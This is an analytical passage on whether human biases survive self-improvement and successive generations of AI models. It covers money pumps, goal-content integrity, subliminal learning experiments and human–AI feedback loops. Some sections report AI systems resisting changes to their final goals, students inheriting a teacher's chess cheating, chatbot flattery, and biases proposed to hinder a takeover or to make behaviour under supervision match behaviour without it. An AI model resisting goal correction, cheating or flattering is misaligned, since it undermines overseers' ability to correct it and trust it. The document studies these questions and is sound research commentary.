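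Some biases will probably remain harder to detect than others. A system can check itself for anchoring, even without knowing the right answer, by answering the same question twice with different irrelevant numbers and seeing whether its answers change. But if nearly all of its sources repeat the same false claim about history, its beliefs may be perfectly consistent, and it could discover the error only through new evidence from outside.

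### Money pumps

Premise 2 requires the bias to harm the system in some way. The usual demonstration that inconsistent preferences harm an agent is a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it with less money and nothing in return.

Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If the traveller would pay at least $1 for each move to a preferred city, they could start in Memphis and pay $1 to go to Chicago, $1 to go from there to New York, and $1 to return to Memphis. They would then be $3 poorer and still prefer Chicago, so they could repeat the loop and lose another $3 each time.

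An agent that sees this coming can stop the pump without changing its preferences. The philosopher Frederic Schick made this point in 1986, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, set out the reasoning step by step. The agent works backwards from the last trade. Suppose it knows that it will get exactly three offers, each costing $1:

1. At the third offer, it would hold B and would pay to get A.
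2. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with A and having paid $3. Refusing means keeping C and having paid $1. It prefers C, so it would refuse.
3. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping A and paying $1 for C. It prefers C, so it accepts.

The agent pays $1 to trade once for something it prefers, then stops trading. It still prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Foresight doesn't defeat every money pump, however. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed one that works on an agent that reasons backwards. The agent again starts with A. This time only the first offer costs anything, and accepting any offer ends the dealing:

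| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to keep A | A, minus $1 | B, because it would accept offer 2 | Accept |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | C, because it would accept offer 3 | Accept |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A | Accept |

The agent could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. It pays $1 because it correctly predicts that it would otherwise swap A for B, which it likes less than A minus a dollar. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a longer version of the scheme that takes more than $1 million from the agent.

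The agent might escape by deciding in advance to refuse every trade and sticking to the plan, but it would then have to turn down offers it prefers at the time. Gustafsson rejects this way out. Even if he's right, he shows only that such preferences are irrational, not that a capable system will get rid of them. For that prediction to hold, the system would also have to expect somebody to set up the trades.

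Other departures from expected utility are safer. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can't rank a Fabergé egg against its lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make the agent prefer it, so the agent isn't indifferent between the two. It might swap the egg for the album and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album.

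This rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, so the agent has no need to change them. The rule works only if the agent's definite preferences aren't circular, so it doesn't help the traveller. But it does weaken Omohundro's broader conclusion that self-improving systems will end up maximising expected utility. Thornley points out that Omohundro's derivation assumed that an agent can rank every pair of options.

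### When a bias isn't worth removing

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives another reason to doubt that exploitable beliefs would soon be corrected. He accepts that a clever bookmaker can take money from an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability. But an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by keeping a few incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

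Omohundro's claim is compatible with this, because he said only that a system would want to remove its irrationalities if doing so did not take too many resources. Whether a bias is worth removing depends on how often it affects a decision and how much is lost each time. An error that wastes one dollar in a million is trivial for a program that manages a household budget. For a system that directs a trillion dollars a year, the same error costs $1 million a year and is probably worth fixing.

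Bostrom likewise expects the drive for self-improvement to be strongest in a system with nearly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. Such a system would therefore be the most likely to correct itself thoroughly, but any faults it kept would also matter most.

The argument also doesn't show what would replace the bias. The traveller could become consistent by reversing any one of its three preferences, which would rank the cities A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. Each ranking ends the circle but leads to a different life. Similarly, a system that gambles when a choice mentions losses and plays safe when it mentions gains could become consistent by always playing safe or always gambling. Both policies are consistent, so something else in the system has to determine which one it adopts.

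### Leanings that a system would protect

Premise 2 fails altogether when the bias is part of the system's goals. Suppose a system cares twice as much about people in country X as about people in country Y. It would value a project that helps 100 people in X at 200 points and one that helps 150 people in Y at 150, so it would choose the first. If it changed itself to value everyone equally, it would choose the second in future. Each such choice would then be 50 points worse by its present goals.

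The system therefore has a reason to refuse to give up a leaning that a human observer might call a prejudice, because it would regard losing that leaning as a mistake. A smarter system would see this reason more clearly. A money pump, which is a series of trades that exploits inconsistent preferences, would not push the system to change, because its choices are perfectly consistent.

Omohundro concluded that the best way for a system to achieve its goals is to keep them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) explains that his chess robot would resist learning to value checkers because it would then play less chess. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity and applies it only to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An agent will readily change its plans and intermediate aims when it learns something new.

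There are exceptions, and some could remove a prejudice. If other agents can inspect a system's goals and refuse to deal with one that undervalues them, the system may gain more by changing its goals than by keeping them. Bostrom describes a related case in which an agent makes keeping its commitments a final goal so that others can trust it. A system might also drop part of its goals if that part is unlikely ever to matter enough to justify the storage it uses. Or it might want to be a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. A system that favoured country X but also wanted to be impartial would have its own reason to remove that bias.

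Whether a more capable system sheds a bias can therefore depend on whether the bias is an error or part of its goals. Suppose a model rejects applicants from some group because it overestimates how often they quit. That belief will lead it to turn away good workers, so a system with the goal of hiring good workers has reason to correct it. But if the model places less value on those applicants' welfare, better information about them need not remove the bias.

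Bostrom makes the general point with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at prediction and planning, and intelligence in Bostrom's sense would help him schedule his pain for Tuesdays.

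This is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would outgrow every human bias. But the argument assumes that the system has definite goals to protect. People often let their values change, partly because, as Bostrom suggests, they don't know exactly what those values are. For example, someone who doesn't much care for children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake. A language model with similarly vague and conflicting goals might protect some and give up others.

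### Whose idea of a flaw?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a sufficiently capable AI would fix its flaws, but only the ones it sees as flaws. A serial killer who becomes more disciplined and intelligent may become more dangerous without becoming kinder. Similarly, an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't wish that it did.

Self-correction could even remove human traits that people like. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has somehow acquired human curiosity. On reflection, it might replace curiosity with a more efficient calculation of what each piece of information is worth, which would be an improvement by Omohundro's standards.

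So far, their argument assumes only that a system judges changes by its current goals, so it would apply as much to an AI with human motives as to one with strange motives. But they also say that AIs by default lack all of the machinery behind human motives. When people are torn between spite and harmony, the wiser ones may tend to choose harmony. An AI might instead be torn between a drive that makes it inflame a user's psychosis and one that makes it invent facts, and it would settle the conflict using other drives just as odd.

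Bostrom gave an earlier version of this warning, borrowing an illustration from Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazines showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, which assumed that a giant insect would find human women attractive. An AI could be even stranger than such a monster, since it need not have evolved, and its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. But Bostrom also allowed that an AI made from a human template, such as a detailed copy of a brain, might inherit human motives. A language model is somewhere between these cases because it imitates human writing rather than copying a human brain, and the two sides disagree about how much of human motivation it picks up from that writing.

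Collier thinks a more capable system may keep a good deal of its human bias. She points out that the most capable models learn from text that encodes human values and ways of thinking, and that when they have acted against people's interests, their motives have looked recognizably human. Chatbots flatter users, which keeps people talking and makes money for the company. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, flew into a jealous rage after it failed to break up a journalist's marriage.

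These examples support her less well than they seem to. A company's profit motive explains why it might train or keep a flattering model, but not what goal, if any, the model has. Sydney had learned from a vast amount of human writing, including many stories about jealous lovers. It could have produced similar words because it had something like jealousy or because the conversation had come to resemble one of those stories, and the transcript would look the same in either case.

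Even so, her examples count against the claim that AIs lack all human motivational machinery. If a model's drives had nothing in common with ours, its failures would not have to follow such familiar patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the resemblance is superficial, but that makes their view harder to test, and their own examples don't establish it. The term "psychosis drive" describes what chatbots have done. Nobody has found such a drive inside a model and shown that it differs from a human wish to please.

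KataGo and some language models provide better evidence of non-human behaviour. KataGo's blunders were unlike a person's, though it learned by self-play and not from human text. Some language models do learn from human text and still respond to gain and loss wording in the opposite direction from people. That is a strange error in handling a question, but it doesn't show a non-human motive, so it gives Yudkowsky and Soares only limited support.

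Neither side has evidence about a system that can rewrite itself. Collier's cases come from models that couldn't, and she agrees that methods that worked on a small model from 2023 may not work on far more capable ones. Yudkowsky and Soares make claims about what reflection would do to drives that nobody has yet identified. The argument about goals strongly supports their warning that a self-editing AI would keep to its own standards, but their claim that those standards would be alien has much weaker support.

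Human-like motives would not be very reassuring, because human motives include jealousy, loyalty to one's own group and the desire for revenge. A system that had any of these among its final goals would have reason to keep them from being changed.

Developers could test part of the disagreement before any system can redesign itself. They could take several copies of a model pretrained on human text, give each a different amount of further training on tasks with checkable answers, and compare how they fail on long projects they carry out on their own. If the models with the most further training failed in ways that no person would, Collier's examples would be a poor guide to later systems. If all of them still failed through flattery, envy or favouritism, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to explain why so much further training had not removed these human faults.

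## How biases could persist or fade over successive generations

Whether a human bias reaches a superintelligence depends on what each system passes on to its successor. The speed of the takeoff doesn't settle this, so there are four cases:

| | Human biases kept | Human biases lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard takeoff** | The last system people studied is a good guide to the new one's biases, though not to its abilities | The last system people studied is a poor guide, and people find out only afterwards |
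| **Gradual takeoff** | People can measure each generation and expect the next to be similar | People can watch the biases shrink and estimate how far they will fall |

Human biases could survive a hard takeoff or fade during a gradual one. If a developer discovered a far more efficient training method and applied it to the same web text and the same raters as before, the result could be a superintelligence within days that had still learned to predict human writing and please human judges. By contrast, AlphaGo went through several versions that people studied closely, and it lost some human habits once DeepMind stopped training it on human games.

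A hard takeoff could also include many generations, since a fast enough loop might complete ten rounds in a weekend. Even a slower loop can advance too quickly for people to keep up if each release is a large jump. Ord warns that self-improvement could in this way prevent society from learning from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

### Four routes between generations

Developers reuse much of their pretraining text, so biases learned from it can return in each generation of models, even if they don't show until later training. Itzhak and colleagues tested whether prior beliefs distort models' judgements about logical arguments. Before instruction training, T5 scored −0.03 and OLMo scored 0.04, so testing only the pretrained versions would have found almost no bias to remove. After instruction training, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32.

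Human ratings can bring back a bias that the previous generation had lost. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering answers increased users' trust in a model and their preference for it. A developer that trains every generation on users' preferences will probably reward flattery every time.

New models also learn from text that older models wrote. Developers generate some of it as training examples and collect more by accident from the web.

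Finally, an AI that designs the training can pass on a leaning without writing any of the text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a model with a given leaning scores existing examples by how well they agree with it, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring ones. The selected examples pass on the leaning even though each may look harmless. This kind of selection becomes more important as AI takes over more of the research.

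### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing every mention of a trait from model-written data may not stop it from spreading. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
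3. Discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Train a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names cats more than it did before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. They also found it when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers.

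This probably happens because the teacher and student start as the same network. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and learning to pick the same numbers pushes the student's internal settings in a similar direction. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the two share a starting point, a small enough step of imitation can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective. Much of the signal lies in the few places where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that hiding those places from the student mostly removes the effect.

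Traits usually don't transfer this way between models with different starting points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports an attempt to pass a love of cats from OLMo to Qwen through lists of numbers. The Qwen student named cats 2.0% of the time before training and 1.2% after. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* cites evidence that traits can pass between different models if the prompts cover a wide enough range of subjects. If a developer pretrains each generation from scratch, an older model's biases are therefore more likely to spread through a broad collection of its answers than through its number lists.

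Nief and colleagues also found that the effect appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common shortcut called LoRA, but not when they updated all the model's weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, Qwen mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%, but in only 12.9% when the prompt left out the standard instruction that had opened every training example. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether these limits apply to the GPT models.

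Skills and cheating can transfer from teacher to student, as favourite animals do. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another student, trained on numbers generated by a teacher that cheated at computer chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

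A third teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student's training data contained no names or French, yet the student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. This result is the most relevant to human biases, because a framing bias is also a habit that appears only under certain conditions. But none of these experiments tested framing or anchoring.

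The chess and French students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens. These probabilities contain much more information than finished text. A company training on its own older model has them, but someone who collects a rival's text from the web does not.

### Ten generations in a row

Cloud and colleagues studied only one step from teacher to student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten such steps. They trained a copy of Qwen on 90 examples that expressed a love of owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the first copy generated. They continued this way, training each new copy on numbers from the one before it, in three separate lines.

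When asked to choose an animal, the first teachers mentioned owls every time. Their students, the first generation, did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The decline slowed over the generations. Each generation's rate was on average about 86% of the previous one's from the first generation to the fifth, and about 93% from the fifth to the tenth. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would disappear or level off.

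Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's internal activity had shifted in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. In the tenth generation, the shift was still more than half as large as in the teachers. When the researchers removed Qwen's standard opening instruction, these students stopped mentioning owls, but part of the shift remained. Adding a student's shift to the original model made that model mention owls even without the instruction. Testing only a model's answers could therefore miss a trait that is still present internally.

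These lines were not typical, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers on the grounds that most of those teachers' answers passed the numbers-only filter. Another teacher answered mostly in words, so its students had few examples to learn from and the trait died out.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery and superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained new models on the previous one's output, which could express the trait openly. When each generation restarted from the original model, the trait mostly held steady or faded. It grew in only 12 of 270 runs on free-form documents, and growth usually made the text less coherent.

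When each generation instead continued from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer the predecessor's answers to the original model's, some traits, such as superstitious optimism, grew in most runs. Restarting each time mostly prevented this, so a developer that keeps updating one model has more reason to watch for growing biases than one that starts afresh.

### A simple model of retention

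An invented example shows how these routes could combine. Let *b* be the strength of a bias, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose it starts at 0.5. Each generation's training removes 30% of the bias, and human data adds back 0.06:

next *b* = 0.7 × *b* + 0.06

These numbers are an illustration, not estimates.

| Generation | With human data | With nothing added back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
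| 1 | 0.410 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.245 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.208 | 0.014 |

With human data, the bias settles at 0.06/0.3 = 0.2 regardless of where it starts. At that level, each generation gains as much bias as it loses. If developers reduced one model's bias to 0.05, the next generation's would be 0.095, and later generations' would rise back toward 0.2.

The starting value of 0.5 depends mostly on the text developers chose for the first model. The 30% removed depends on how much they train on checkable answers, how well they test for bias, and whether they act on what they find. The 0.06 added depends on which human text they reuse and who rates the answers. Either halving the amount added or doubling the share removed would lower the final level to 0.1, but doubling the share removed would get there sooner.

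It would be hard to reduce the human bias added in each generation to zero. In one experiment in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), each generation learned from text written by its predecessor but started from the same pretrained weights. Comparing the results with a simple model of copying suggested that there was a source of knowledge outside the chain. Pretrained weights could supply human biases in the same way, even if nobody added new human text.

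In this example, a bias can also reinforce itself through model-written data. If that data strengthens the bias by 20% in each generation before training removes 30%, the bias settles at 0.375 instead of 0.2. If the data strengthens it by 43% or more, the bias grows until it reaches the top of the scale.

A constant rate of removal may also be too optimistic, since the losses slowed in the owl experiment. This model also can't represent a bias that reverses, as framing did in some language models.

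The calculation is in generations, not years. If each generation takes three months, ten take two and a half years, and people could see the bias falling and check whether something else was replacing it. If each takes a few hours, all ten fit into a weekend. Without human data, the human bias would then be almost gone before anybody had measured it, while with human data it would still be near 0.2.

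### Biased advice and biased users

People make the choices behind these numbers, and they increasingly ask AI for advice. Suppose a committee setting the highest acceptable failure rate for a new model reads in an AI-written briefing that the last model failed 8% of its tests. The committee may settle on a limit near 8% simply because it saw that number. If it then asks the AI to check the limit, the same number may have influenced the AI too.

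In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested part of a loop in which bias passes from people to an AI and back to people. They showed 50 people groups of 12 faces and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. New participants then judged faces and saw the network's answer after each judgement. They answered "more sad" about 50% of the time at first and 61% of the time in the last block of trials.

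The participants gave their own answers before they saw the network's, and these independent answers became more biased. Asking a committee to write down its view before reading an AI's advice may therefore not protect it from the AI's bias for long. When other people replaced the network, the bias did not grow.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point bias, it reproduced that bias, but after training on random answers with the same bias, it called every group sad. This suggests that the risk is greatest for judgements on which people disagree, which probably include many choices about a takeoff. Accurate AI advice, however, improved people's judgement.

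Similar things happen with more consequential decisions. *BiasLab* (2026) found that people chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they worked alone, but followed a race-biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time. Marin-Llobet and colleagues add that people pushed back only when the bias was extreme. *BiasLab* also found that language models consistently favoured using AI in hiring, and advises organisations not to rely on a model's opinion when deciding whether to adopt AI. The same advice seems sensible for a company deciding how much of its research to hand over to AI.

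Users can also influence how biased a model's responses are. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured nine biases in eight models with no earlier message from a user, after a neutral message, and after a biased one. Compared with no message, a biased message increased the strength of bias in six of the models by 0.022 to 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1.

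Most of this increase came from having any earlier message. In Llama 3.1 8B, average bias rose from 0.350 to 0.436 after a neutral message but only to 0.401 after a biased one. Users did not pass on their particular bias either. A message that showed loss aversion, for example, was no more likely to produce loss aversion in the model than some other bias. The scores also don't measure direction, so part of the increase could be in biases that people don't have.

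Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that a feedback loop is already running, in which biased models influence decisions, those decisions enter new training data, and each generation becomes more biased than the last. The studies they cite support this for some hidden social prejudices, but errors about probability have shrunk in newer models. Glickman and Sharot's experiment didn't test the full loop, because it made people more biased but did not train another network on their answers. The evidence that biased advice changes people's judgement is much stronger than the evidence that the change accumulates from one model to the next.

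### Which human leanings are worth keeping?

In the retention model, anything that training removes counts as bias, but people may want to keep some human leanings. Someone who rejects an unfair split of $100 and goes home with nothing has made a mistake if only money matters, but not if fairness matters too. Reciprocity, the habit of treating others as they have treated us, lets rivals who expect to meet again reach agreements. In the example of the two AI companies, the threat to stop pausing if the other company stopped was a form of reciprocity. Caution is also valuable when an error can't be undone.

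These are mostly values, not errors, but training doesn't automatically distinguish the two. The reasoning models Li and Shirado tested gave less to others than conversational models did, even though no one had asked them to be less generous.

The human leanings towards reciprocity, caution and fairness each have a version that many people would rather remove. Reciprocity can turn into favouritism towards one's own group, and caution into resistance to any change. People also disagree about what is fair. Developers would have to decide which version of each to keep, and a gradual takeoff would at least let others see the results and object.

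Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed deliberately building human limits, including errors, into AI. They wanted a system with general intelligence that was no more capable than an average person. It would have at most 10 gigabytes of storage, slow memory access, and no ability to rewrite its own code.

They also listed 14 human biases that might make an AI safer. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long tasks take, would stop it from planning a successful takeover. Status quo bias would make inaction attractive. The spotlight effect, which makes people overestimate how closely others are watching them, would lead it to behave the same way with or without supervision.

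Most of these biases could also do harm. A system with the planning fallacy might start a dangerous project because it expected the project to be easy. Trazzi and Yampolskiy hoped that confirmation bias would strengthen a belief that helping humans is useful, but it would strengthen the opposite belief just as well. They warned developers to add such biases with caution.

Built-in errors are also a weak way to restrain a system that can correct itself. The system would have reason to remove the planning fallacy, but it would have reason to protect caution if that were one of its goals. If developers know how to instil a value, it is therefore more likely to last than a built-in error.

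Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledged that their design assumes the first general AI will imitate the human brain. They also acknowledged that such tight limits might make general intelligence impossible, and that preventing self-improvement might make the system harder for people to correct. They concluded that nobody could build a safe superintelligence from this design. Two years later, in *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), they pointed out that standardised data on human limits did not exist, so a developer who wanted to copy those limits would have had trouble identifying them.

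Competition is another obstacle. A commenter on the forum post *Building safer AGI by introducing artificial stupidity* objected that the plan works only if everyone adopts it, but each developer gains by making its AI slightly smarter than its rivals'. A co-author replied that he saw the proposal mainly as a way to contain AI during safety testing, and that several limited systems could help people design safer ones. Using limited systems this way requires a takeoff gradual enough for people to build and learn from them. It would also give the systems a part in planning their successors, and the planning fallacy would make them worse at that work.
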